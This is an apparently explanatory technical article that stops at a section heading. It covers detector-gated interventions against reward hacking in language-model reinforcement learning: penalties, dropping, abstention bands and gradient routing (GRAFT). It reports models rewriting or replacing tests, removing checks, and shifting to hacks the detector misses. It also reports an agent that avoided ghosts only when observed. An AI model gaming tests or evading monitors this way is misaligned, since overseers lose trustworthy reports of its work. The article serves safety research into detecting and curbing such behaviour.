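# Abstention bands and fallback rules for training interventions triggered by a detector

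## What a detector-triggered training intervention is, and why it needs a middle zone

A detector-triggered training intervention changes how a machine-learning model trains on an example only when an automatic detector scores that example as undesirable. Researchers use these interventions to keep language models from learning behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce, such as cheating on the tests that grade their code. Because detectors make mistakes, developers can limit the intervention to examples with high scores and write a separate rule for examples the detector cannot classify confidently. The scores covered by that rule form the abstention band.

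### Training on sampled answers

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how likely each next piece is, and training changes these numbers in steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes which direction to move each weight to make the wanted outputs more likely (the gradient), and moves the weight slightly in that direction.

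In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers to a question, a grading program gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training step makes high-reward answers more likely. For example, DeepSeek's models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths or coding problem and 0 otherwise, as Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

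Many of the experiments in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of them, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 answers in a group of 16 earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because each advantage is relative to the group, changing one answer's reward also shifts the advantages of the other 15.

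The arithmetic is the same whether or not the four answers deserved their reward. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a simple case in which a model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can either find the expression or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The paper counts an answer as a hack when the test passes but the puzzle remains unsolved. Hacks need not involve code. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also trained a model to answer medical questions under a reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and the model learned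 to agree.

### Detectors, scores and thresholds

A detector gives each training example a score for some undesired property, and in most of what follows that property is reward hacking. Three kinds are common:

- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Probes are cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.
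- A language-model judge is a second language model with written instructions to rate the example. Wong and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, rate answers from 0 to 10.
- A rule is a fixed check, such as a keyword search. In one toy task of Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the reward wrongly pays for padding words, and the rule catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but never "indeed".

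The form of a detector's score limits where a developer can set thresholds. A keyword rule returns only yes or no, so it can't have a middle zone. A judge that returns whole numbers allows only a few thresholds, and Wong and colleagues found that this made their judge's error rate harder to control. A probe's score varies continuously, so a developer can set a threshold anywhere in its range.

A gated intervention changes training on an example only if the detector's score meets a condition. Penalising a flagged answer subtracts from its reward, and dropping it leaves it out of the update. Routing lets a flagged answer update only a chosen subset of the model's parameters, called the removable parameters, which developers switch off after training.

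The simplest condition is a single threshold, with the intervention applied to every example that scores above it. Such a gate can go wrong in two ways. A wrong intervention hits a clean example (with routing, the name for this is false routing). A missed case is an undesired example on which the gate does not intervene. Three rates describe how often these things happen:

- The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that the detector flags.
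- Recall is the share of undesired examples that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are undesired.

Precision depends heavily on how common undesired examples are, so a detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision. If only one example in fifty is undesired, wrongly flagging even a small percentage of the rest can produce more false detections than true ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology text with 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it removes from the training data is harmless.

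A score is calibrated if it equals the true probability that the example is undesired, so 30% of answers with a calibrated score of 0.3 are hacks. Raw scores are seldom guaranteed to be calibrated. For example, a judge doesn't produce a rating of 7 out of 10 in a way that makes it a 70% probability.

### The three-zone rule

A gate with a middle zone has two thresholds on the detector's score. If an example scores above the upper threshold, the intervention applies. If it scores below the lower threshold, it counts as clean and is used for ordinary training. Scores between the two fall in the abstention band, where a fallback rule determines what happens instead of the detector's score. The fallback might be ordinary training, leaving the example out, or running a second detector that needs more compute.

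An example with invented numbers shows what the second threshold adds. Its scale is realistic, since the coding runs of Wong and colleagues sampled about 100,000 answers (16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step, for 400 steps). Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 answers are hacks, and that the two thresholds sort the answers as follows.

| Zone | Hacks | Clean answers | All answers | Share that are hacks |
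|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top: intervene | 1,200 | 490 | 1,690 | 71% |
| Middle: fallback rule | 500 | 4,410 | 4,910 | 10% |
| Bottom: treat as clean | 300 | 93,100 | 93,400 | 0.3% |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2% |

With a single threshold at the lower cut, the gate would flag every answer in the top two zones. That makes 6,600 answers, of which 1,700 are hacks. Recall would be 85% and the false-positive rate 5%, the same rate at which Wong and colleagues set their standard thresholds. But precision would be only 26%, so about three in four interventions would hit an honest answer.

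A single threshold at the upper cut raises precision to 71% and lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5%, but recall drops to 60% and 800 hacks train the model as if they were good work.

The two zones differ in ways the averages don't show. In the top zone, the gate hits about 0.4 clean answers for every hack it catches. Extending the intervention to the middle zone would catch 500 more hacks but hit 4,410 more clean answers, nearly nine for each hack. An intervention that is worthwhile in the top zone may well not be worthwhile in the middle. But the middle zone contains a quarter of all the hacks in less than 5% of the answers, so it is too important to ignore and small enough to treat separately.

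Nine in ten answers in the uncertain band are clean, so a calibrated detector would give answers there an average score of about 0.1. When the undesired behaviour is rare, an example can score higher than most others and still be more likely clean than not. A developer who centred the band on 0.5, because that looks like the point of greatest doubt, would therefore put it in a very different place.

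Two measures from the theory of classifiers that can abstain describe the gate as a whole. Coverage is the share of examples on which the classifier gives a verdict, and selective risk is its error rate on those examples. In the example, the gate gives a verdict on 95,090 answers, a coverage of 95%, and is wrong on 790 of them, a selective risk of 0.8%. If it had to give a verdict on every answer, it would be wrong on 1.3% of them with the upper cut alone and 5.2% with the lower cut alone. Choosing the thresholds requires weighing the harm from each kind of error as well as these figures, because a gate that never intervened would be wrong on only 2% of answers, fewer than with the lower cut alone, but would miss every hack.

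Abstaining alone does not remove the hacks in the band. If the fallback rule is ordinary training, the model learns from those 500 hacks as well as the 300 below the lower threshold, so all 800 are missed cases.

### Gating training and gating deployment

Similar gates already operate on deployed models. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini, and combined a probe with a language-model classifier. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, is designed partly so that a probe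 can stop a request before the model produces its next token (a small piece of text).

A mistake by a gate of this kind affects one request, either by blocking an innocent question or by letting a harmful request through. That can be serious, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model therefore doesn't adapt to the detector, though attackers may learn to evade it.

In training, errors accumulate in the weights. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers to their puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Around 1.2% of these were hacks, which the filter could not remove because a hack passes the test by definition. They fine-tuned several models on the answers and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The models' hacking rate was near zero when reinforcement learning began, but it peaked at 80–90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.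 In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked on 96% of puzzles. Neither model had learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

For comparison, dropping only the top zone in the worked example would leave 800 hacks among 98,310 answers, or 0.8%. The comparison is loose, because Khalifa and colleagues gave full reward for every hack during reinforcement learning and used no detector, and the hacking rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same fine-tuning, stayed close to zero. Still, missing only a small share of hacks clearly doesn't guarantee a small effect. The size of that share also matters. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks from 5% to 20% in a dataset of fixed size, all three small models they tested took up hacking most slowly at 5%.

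Ward and colleagues explain that this growth happens in reinforcement learning because the examples come from the current model, so a hack that earns reward in one step makes further hacks more likely in the next. In a fixed dataset, the share of bad examples stays the same as the model changes. Wrong interventions can build up in the same way as hacks. Repeatedly penalizing one honest style of answer makes that style rarer, which leaves the model fewer examples from which to relearn it.

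The model also changes in response to the gate, because hacks that escape the detector keep their reward and training selects for them. Wong and colleagues saw this with their judge, which was more likely to overlook a hack when a block of explanation followed the code. Such blocks appeared in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks in runs with the judge. They also simulated detectors that were wrong at random on 10% or 30% of answers. These matched or beat the real probe and judge, even where the real detectors had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike a real detector's errors, random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. Accuracy measured before the run was therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work during it.

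*hacktrace* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector scored code by the words in it, and training penalised answers according to that score. In the later part of training, 46% of the answers that passed the tests were cheating, and the detector's AUC was between 0.13 and 0.18. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5. This detector usually gave the honest answer the higher score. A gate that intervened on high scores would have acted mostly on honest answers, and a band between two thresholds would not have prevented this.

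Such changes are called drift, which is a change during training in the examples, in the share that are undesired, or in what a given score means. The counts in the worked example describe one moment of a run. As the model adapts, hacks can move from the top zone into the middle and from the middle into the bottom, even if both thresholds stay fixed. Some of the mismatch can exist before the model adapts. In *hacktrace*, two detectors scored 7% and 3% of honest answers above 0.5 in test data, but 17% and 9% of honest answers that passed the tests in training.

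### The standing of the idea

"Abstention band" describes several lines of work rather than an established method for training language models. Researchers have no dedicated benchmark for comparing designs.

The oldest of these lines of work concerns classifiers with a reject option, which date back to the 1970s according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). One approach assigns penalties to errors and to abstaining, then finds the rule with the lowest total penalty. Another fixes the coverage and minimises the risk, or fixes the risk and maximises the coverage. The paper also distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. A band of middling scores addresses only ambiguity, since a new kind of hack may score well below the band.

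Related research on three-way decisions uses the two-threshold rule directly. Yao's version accepts above one probability, rejects below another and defers in between. *CATWAY* (2026) applies it to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. In a credit-approval example from the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026), applicants go to manual review if their probability of being safe is between 0.286 and 0.947. These limits are far from symmetric around 0.5 because they follow from the costs of the decisions.

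Some training methods have three zones but don't test an abstention band. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) sort questions into three ranges by how strongly a model's sampled answers agree, and apply a different training rule in each. But their score measures confidence in an answer, and the most cautious rule applies to the lowest range, where a question contributes nothing to the update if no candidate answer passes a check. In the middle range, the model trains on the majority answer.

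Shilov and colleagues come closer with a routing method that divides training data into examples a classifier confidently labels as unwanted, those it confidently labels as wanted, and an unlabelled group for the uncertain ones. Examples in the unlabelled group update all the parameters, as in ordinary training. But in their controlled experiment, which aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they filled this group with a random 75% of the English stories and a varying share of the Spanish ones, rather than with examples a classifier was uncertain about. The experiment tests how well routing works when some examples are unlabelled, but doesn't establish where a real detector's uncertain range should begin and end.

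## Penalising or dropping the examples a detector flags

The simplest gated interventions change only how much an answer counts in the training update. A developer can reduce an answer's reward by an amount that grows with the detector's score, reduce it by a fixed amount if the score is above a threshold, or drop answers above the threshold from the update. None of these methods has an abstention band. The first gives uncertain answers an intermediate penalty, while the other two apply either in full or not at all, depending on which side of the threshold the score falls.

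### The arithmetic of the three actions

Let R be the reward an answer would otherwise earn, s the detector's score between 0 and 1, t the threshold, and w the penalty weight, which is the size of the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct solution. If a correct solution earns 1, the actions work as follows:

- **Proportional penalty:** every answer earns R − w × s.
- **Fixed penalty:** an answer earns R − w if s is at least t, and R otherwise.
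- **Dropping:** an answer with s of at least t leaves its group. It no longer counts towards the group's average or standard deviation, and its own reward has no effect on the weights.

Take the group of 16 answers from the previous section, in which 4 answers earned 1 and 12 earned 0. Suppose that one of the four is a hack with a score of 0.8, another is an honest solution with a score of 0.4, and all the other answers score 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the advantages are:

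| Answer | No gate | Proportional penalty | Fixed penalty | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, score 0.8 | +1.73 | +0.32 | −0.48 | no effect |
| Honest solution, score 0.4 | +1.73 | +1.44 | +2.08 | +2.00 |
| Other honest solutions, score 0.1 | +1.73 | +2.29 | +2.08 | +2.00 |
| Failed attempts, score 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.53 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

The fixed penalty makes the hack count as a failed attempt. Dropping removes the hack but doesn't train the model to avoid it. Both methods treat everything below the threshold as clean, so the solution with a score of 0.4 gets full credit. If that solution had been a hack, it would have gained the same +2.08 or +2.00, which is more than it would have gained with no gate. Taking the reward away from one hack makes the remaining rewarded answers stand out more, including any hacks the detector missed.

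The proportional penalty has no threshold, so it has no abstention band. Every answer is penalised in proportion to its score, which lowers the reward for an uncertain solution relative to solutions with lower scores. This is reasonable if the scores are calibrated. In that case, 40% of answers with a score of 0.4 are hacks, and penalising each answer by 0.4 gives the same total penalty as a perfect detector would apply to the hacks alone, although part of it falls on honest answers.

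In the table, the hack still has a positive advantage under the proportional penalty because its reward of 0.2 is higher than the −0.1 for a failed attempt. Doubling the weight would lower the hack's advantage to −1.46, but also lower the uncertain solution's to +0.76.

The effect of a penalty can depend on its weight. *hacktrace* trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems with prompts that permitted cheating, and applied a proportional penalty based on an activation probe. Without a penalty, 82% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating. The share was 81% at a weight of 0.5, 30% at a weight of 1 and 3% at a weight of 10. The paper's explanation is that at weights of 1 or less, a detected hack can still earn more than an honest failure. With longer training, the cheating disappeared at a weight of 1 but not at 0.5.

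### How strong to make the penalty

Wong and colleagues compared all three actions by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments, with ten random seeds per setting.

- In the coding environment, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The loophole was that the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests.
- In the medical environment, an answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient's suggestion.
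- In the biography environment, the model wrote a paragraph about a famous person and earned points for detail, factual correctness and quality. Detail counted double, so inventing facts paid.

The standard intervention in the coding environment subtracted 3 points whenever a probe or judge flagged an answer, but most runs still ended in hacking. The researchers then varied the action taken on flagged answers, the penalty weight (0.5, 1 or 2) and the probe's threshold. They set the thresholds for nominal false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the actual rates on the coding answers were different.

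To compare these settings, they measured the detector's share of the reward, defined as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Settings with a larger share had fewer runs that ended in hacking (r = −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. The correlation pools settings that differ in several ways, so it does not separate the effect of a heavier penalty from that of a lower threshold.

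The heaviest proportional penalty caused a different failure. At a weight of 2, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that correct answers fell below half their original rate without any of the usual hacking. A penalty this heavy can cancel the reward for doing the task, even at middling detector scores. It could reach 6 points in these runs, so an honest, correct solution with a detector score of 0.5 would earn 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, the same as code that compiles but makes no attempt at the problem and has a detector score of 0. In one run in the paper, nearly all the flagged answers were honest, and correctness fell to zero after about 250 steps. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

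A model trained against a detector can also come to satisfy it while still misbehaving, so a stronger penalty isn't always safer.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of graded gate. A classifier estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, and training multiplies the answer's reward by that probability raised to a power, which was 2 for flattery and excessive length and 3 for cheating on code. The method has no threshold on individual answers and no abstention band, and it heavily penalises answers the classifier is unsure about. An answer judged equally likely to be genuine or exploitative keeps a quarter of its reward at a power of 2 and an eighth at a power of 3.

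This method worked because few genuine answers fell in the middle. Among answers with high rewards, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of cheating on code fell from 57% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 18%, while the share of problems solved rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Multiplication also can't turn a positive reward negative, as subtracting a large penalty can. But higher powers began to suppress genuine answers too.

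### When hacking stops paying

Wong and colleagues explained part of their results by comparing what a hack and an honest attempt earn on average. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. A hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and the detector catches it nine times in ten:

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and succeeds about 35% of the time, the average at the point when hacking took off. The detector wrongly flags one in ten:

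honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore pay better. (The paper describes the false flags as falling on correct attempts, but its figure of about 1.25 requires them to fall on 10% of all honest attempts. If they fell only on correct ones, the result would be about 1.45.)

The paper doesn't work out how accurate the detector has to be, but the break-even point follows from its figures. If the detector is right with probability a on hacks and honest attempts alike, the two strategies earn the same when

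3.5 − 3a = 0.5 + 1.05 − 3(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.825. At an accuracy of 82.5%, both earn 1.025 points. Below that, hacking pays better.

The same reasoning gives a more general condition, which is again an extension of the paper's calculation. Honest attempts pay better when

w × (recall − false-positive rate) > 1 − p

where p is the share of honest attempts that succeed. With p at 35%, the left side must exceed 0.65. At a weight of 0.5 it can't, because even a perfect detector reaches only 0.5. This fits the failure of light penalties in the experiments. At a weight of 2, an accuracy of just over 66% would be enough.

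The model's success rate on each problem also matters, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. With a detector that is 90% accurate and a penalty weight of 1, hacking still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. Easier problems leave less to gain from a hack, and Wong and colleagues found less hacking when they trained on them, with or without a detector. Without a detector, all the runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of the runs on easy ones.

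Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle tests penalties without detector errors, because a simple comparison of files catches every hack. A hack scored 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 points instead of 1, while an honest failure scored 0. By the condition above, honest attempts score higher on average once the model solves more than 75%, 50% or 25% of the puzzles respectively. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. Even a penalised hack scored more than an honest failure, but this model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. Penalties of this size would reduce hacking much less on problems the model rarely solves.

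The condition can also be applied to the invented gate in the previous section. Its upper threshold had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a difference of 0.595. With a weight of 1 and p at 35%, penalising only the top zone would leave hacking profitable. Extending the penalty to the middle zone would raise the difference to 0.80 and make hacking unprofitable, but would penalise 4,410 more clean answers. Raising the weight to 1.1 would also make hacking unprofitable, without penalising the middle zone. A developer may therefore be able to deter hacking without acting on uncertain answers, provided the detector's misses are spread evenly across kinds of hack.

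### Why random errors do less harm

That proviso is a demanding one. It held for the simulated detectors of Wong and colleagues because their errors were random.

If a detector misses a random 10% of hacks in the coding environment, every kind of hack earns 0.8 points on average, and honest attempts remain the better choice. But if the 10% it misses are all of one kind, that kind earns the full 3.5 points every time, so training makes it more common. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the detector never flags these hacks. In the toy tasks of Ward and colleagues, penalising the detectable hacks left the model with a high rate of undetectable ones.

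Wrong interventions follow the same pattern. Random false flags on 10% of honest attempts take an average of 0.3 points from each kind of honest answer. If the false flags always fall on one style of honest solution, a correct answer in that style gets only 0.5 points, the same as code that compiles but fails the tests.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and found a similar split. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the model being trained could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first. A penalty based on a detector's flags is part of the reward, so the same should hold for the detector's errors.

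The survey also gives a formula for the slowdown. When a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, they multiply the useful part of the reward by

1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

For a detector, this equals recall minus the false-positive rate, the same difference as in the break-even condition. It is 0.8 for a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, 0.4 at 70%, and zero at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

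In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training in which the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30%, a rate at which the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, a grader wrongly accepted any answer with a feature the model could easily produce, and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

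A detector's average error rates before training can mislead, as they did for two judges that Wong and colleagues tested. On coding answers, Qwen3 235B had a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, a difference of 0.64. GLM 5.1 had a difference of 0.63. Both are just short of the 0.65 needed to break even, with no advantage for GLM 5.1. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1, the larger of the two judges, lost less of its accuracy during training.

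### Dropping instead of penalising

Dropping a flagged answer puts less pressure on the model than penalising it, because the answer earns neither reward nor punishment. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, dropping answers flagged by a probe prevented the drift in scores that penalties caused, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping answers flagged by a judge brought no benefit.

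Dropping was unreliable even with perfect labels. When the researchers dropped every answer that was truly a hack, hacking still rose sharply in 4 of 10 runs. This was partly because they counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests, and no penalty counteracted this.

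Answers that mix honest work with tampering may well get middling detector scores and fall in the abstention band, where ordinary training would keep rewarding the tampering.

Dropping flagged answers also loses training data. If the detector flags many answers in a group, few remain to compare, and if those all have the same reward, the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Frequent false flags therefore shrink the batch, but dropping honest answers doesn't push the model away from them the way penalising them does.

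Dropping examples can work much better before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues removed all the hacks from their fine-tuning dataset, then ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B with no penalty. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition.

Filtering requires a reliable check of every answer in the dataset, but only once, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a one-time check is feasible and a penalty otherwise. Their result doesn't show that filtering is enough in general, because Qwen2.5-7B did not discover the hack by itself during reinforcement learning. Two of the eight models they tested did, and a clean dataset might not have stopped them.

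### High recall or few wrong interventions

Wong and colleagues used their coding results to redesign the interventions in the medical and biography environments. They lowered the detector's threshold to raise its recall and replaced some hard training problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and, when the detector was a probe, switched from penalising flagged examples to dropping them. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a detector.

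| Environment and detector | Standard penalty | Redesigned intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both redesigned interventions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version did not reduce it. The researchers undid the changes one at a time and found that each had contributed.

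The biography results were less uniform. The lower threshold and the better judge were both critical to success with the judge. With the probe, the easier problems and the switch to dropping made hacking slightly worse. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, so most hacks went unaddressed whether flagged examples were penalised or dropped. The judge stopped the model from padding biographies with invented details, but the reference text supported only 32% of the model's factual claims, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

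Based on these experiments, Wong and colleagues recommend setting detectors for high recall and accepting more false positives. The break-even condition partly supports this, since lowering the threshold helps as long as recall rises by more than the false-positive rate. But the condition does not account for how common hacks are, and therefore for how many honest answers the gate wrongly flags for each hack it catches.

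The harm from a false positive also depends on the action taken. The redesigned medical probe caught 75% of hacks in held-out data but flagged 48% of clean answers. Dropping those clean answers did not seriously harm the model, but penalising them might.

In the coding environment, one run with a low threshold weakened the probe. The probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, and the run penalised them. No hacking emerged, so every penalty was applied to an answer that wasn't a hack. By the end of the run the probe flagged almost nothing, and its recall on a saved set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. This damage was not visible in the model's answers, which on their own made the run look like a complete success.

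The recommendation is based on experiments with one small model, in environments where hacking soon takes over once it starts. The experiments compared low thresholds with high ones, but none used a separate rule for middling scores. They show that ignoring uncertain answers can let hacking through, but not that penalising or dropping those answers is the best way to handle them.

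## Routing flagged examples into removable parameters

Penalising and dropping both change how much a flagged answer counts. Routing does not change the reward, but confines the answer's update to the removable parameters. A model can therefore hack throughout training and, if the method works, stop hacking when developers switch those parameters off.

### Where gradient routing comes from

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique. Each example passes through the whole network as usual. The training program then multiplies the gradient in each part of the network by a weight that depends on the example's label. A weight of 0 stops that part from learning from the example, and a weight of 1 lets it learn normally.

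To remove an ability, the researchers added new neurons to a model, routed the unwanted examples to them and deleted them after training. They tried this on a small language model trained on children's stories, treating the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, leaving them out of training removed the ability most robustly. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than leaving out the labelled stories did, but the model also became worse at other stories.

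Cloud and colleagues explain this tolerance for missing labels by absorption. Labelled examples create features in the removable region, and these features also help the network predict similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the error that would otherwise train the rest of the network to learn the same features. The removable region must be active on unlabelled examples for this to work. A rival design, in which each example passes through only one module per layer, did not show this effect.

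The paper also tested reinforcement learning on a 5×5 grid, where an agent could reach a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. They could observe the outcome in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. Penalising the agent for reaching ghosts in observed episodes taught it to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ones otherwise. With routing, the agent learned separate diamond and ghost modules, and the diamond module alone performed reasonably well even when only 1% of squares were under observation. This is weak evidence that routing was necessary, because *Interpreting Gradient Routing’s Scalable Oversight Experiment* reports that ordinary training does about as well if stopped early.

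### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the technique to pretrained language models. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), freezes the original weights and adds a kept adapter and a removable adapter, which the paper calls "retain" and "forget". Each adapter is a small set of new neurons in every layer. Together they add about 0.7% to Qwen3-8B's parameter count. Both output zero at first, so adding them does not change the model's initial behaviour.

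Each training step has four parts:

1. The model samples answers with both adapters switched on. The answers earn their usual reward, and the detector flags some of them.
2. The training program computes advantages as in GRPO, except that the average it subtracts includes only the group's unflagged answers. The standard deviation still includes all of them.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the removable adapter, at double strength.
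4. The model also answers prompts from a second environment, called the anchor environment, with the removable adapter switched off. These answers update only the kept adapter, which trains the model in the form that developers will deploy.

After training, developers delete the removable adapter.

For example, in the group of 16 answers from the previous section, four earned a reward of 1, and the detector flagged one of those four as a hack. The average reward of the 15 unflagged answers is 0.2, and the standard deviation of rewards across the whole group is about 0.43.

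| Answer | Advantage | Weight in the kept adapter's update | Weight in the removable adapter's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | +1.85 | 0 | +3.70 |
| Each of 3 unflagged solutions | +1.85 | +1.85 | +1.85 |
| Each of 12 failed attempts | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

The changed average of 0.2 balances the kept adapter's updates, because the advantages of the 15 unflagged answers then add up to zero. With the ordinary average of 0.25, they would add up to −1.73, because the hack's positive advantage would no longer reach this adapter. The adapter would then mostly learn to make sampled answers less likely, which Ward and colleagues found made the deployed model less stable.

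Doubling the removable adapter's update makes up for the update that the kept adapter doesn't receive. Without the doubling, the model as a whole would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, so the detector would act as a mild penalty. The Adam optimiser would otherwise cancel much of the doubling because it divides updates by their recent size. GRAFT prevents this by calculating that size as if there were no routing.

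### Why the detector's verdict stays out of the reward

In the table, the flagged hack has the same advantage as an honest solution, and a hack the detector missed would have that advantage too. The total strength of the update is also the same whether or not the detector flags the hack. The model that samples the answers therefore gets no benefit from switching to hacks that escape detection, whereas under a penalty it would avoid the whole penalty by switching.

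This equality is approximate. It assumes the two adapters are the same size, and the changed average introduces a small difference because it includes an unflagged answer's own reward.

Routing a flagged answer affects the kept adapter much as dropping it would, since the adapter learns nothing from the answer either way. The two methods differ in which answers the model samples next. If training drops every detected hack, the only hacks it reinforces are undetected ones. Under GRAFT, the full model can continue to use the detected hack, which already earns full reward.

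### The number-puzzle experiment

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, using the same fine-tuning data, which includes a small share of hacks. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B hacked on 4.7% of puzzles. On 2.0% it replaced the test with one that always passes, on 1.6% it removed the check that each number is used once, and on 0.8% it substituted an easier problem. The detector caught every case of a replaced test and none of the other hacks, so its initial recall was about 43%.

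Reinforcement learning with no intervention led the model to replace the test in most of its answers, and two of the three runs collapsed. Penalizing flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove the number check instead, on about 26% of puzzles. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the detector's verdicts would have seen no sign of hacking in this model.

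With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, the overall hacking rate was 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. The task score was 79.2%, compared with 60.2% for the starting model, though elsewhere the paper puts the improvement at roughly 16 points. The hacks the detector couldn't identify never became common, even before deletion.

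Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself to stop the hacking. When the researchers trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model matched GRAFT's task performance but still hacked on about 22% of puzzles.

The anchor updates, which used ordinary programming problems, had little effect here. Without them, the hacking rate was 0.4% and the task score was 77.8%. Training on the anchor problems alone improved the puzzle score only slightly, so this training doesn't explain the gain.

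GRAFT's advantage also depended on how many prompts allowed hacking. In a variant where only half of them did, GRAFT performed only as well as inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterwards. All the methods reached about the same task performance there.

### Six small environments and lower recall

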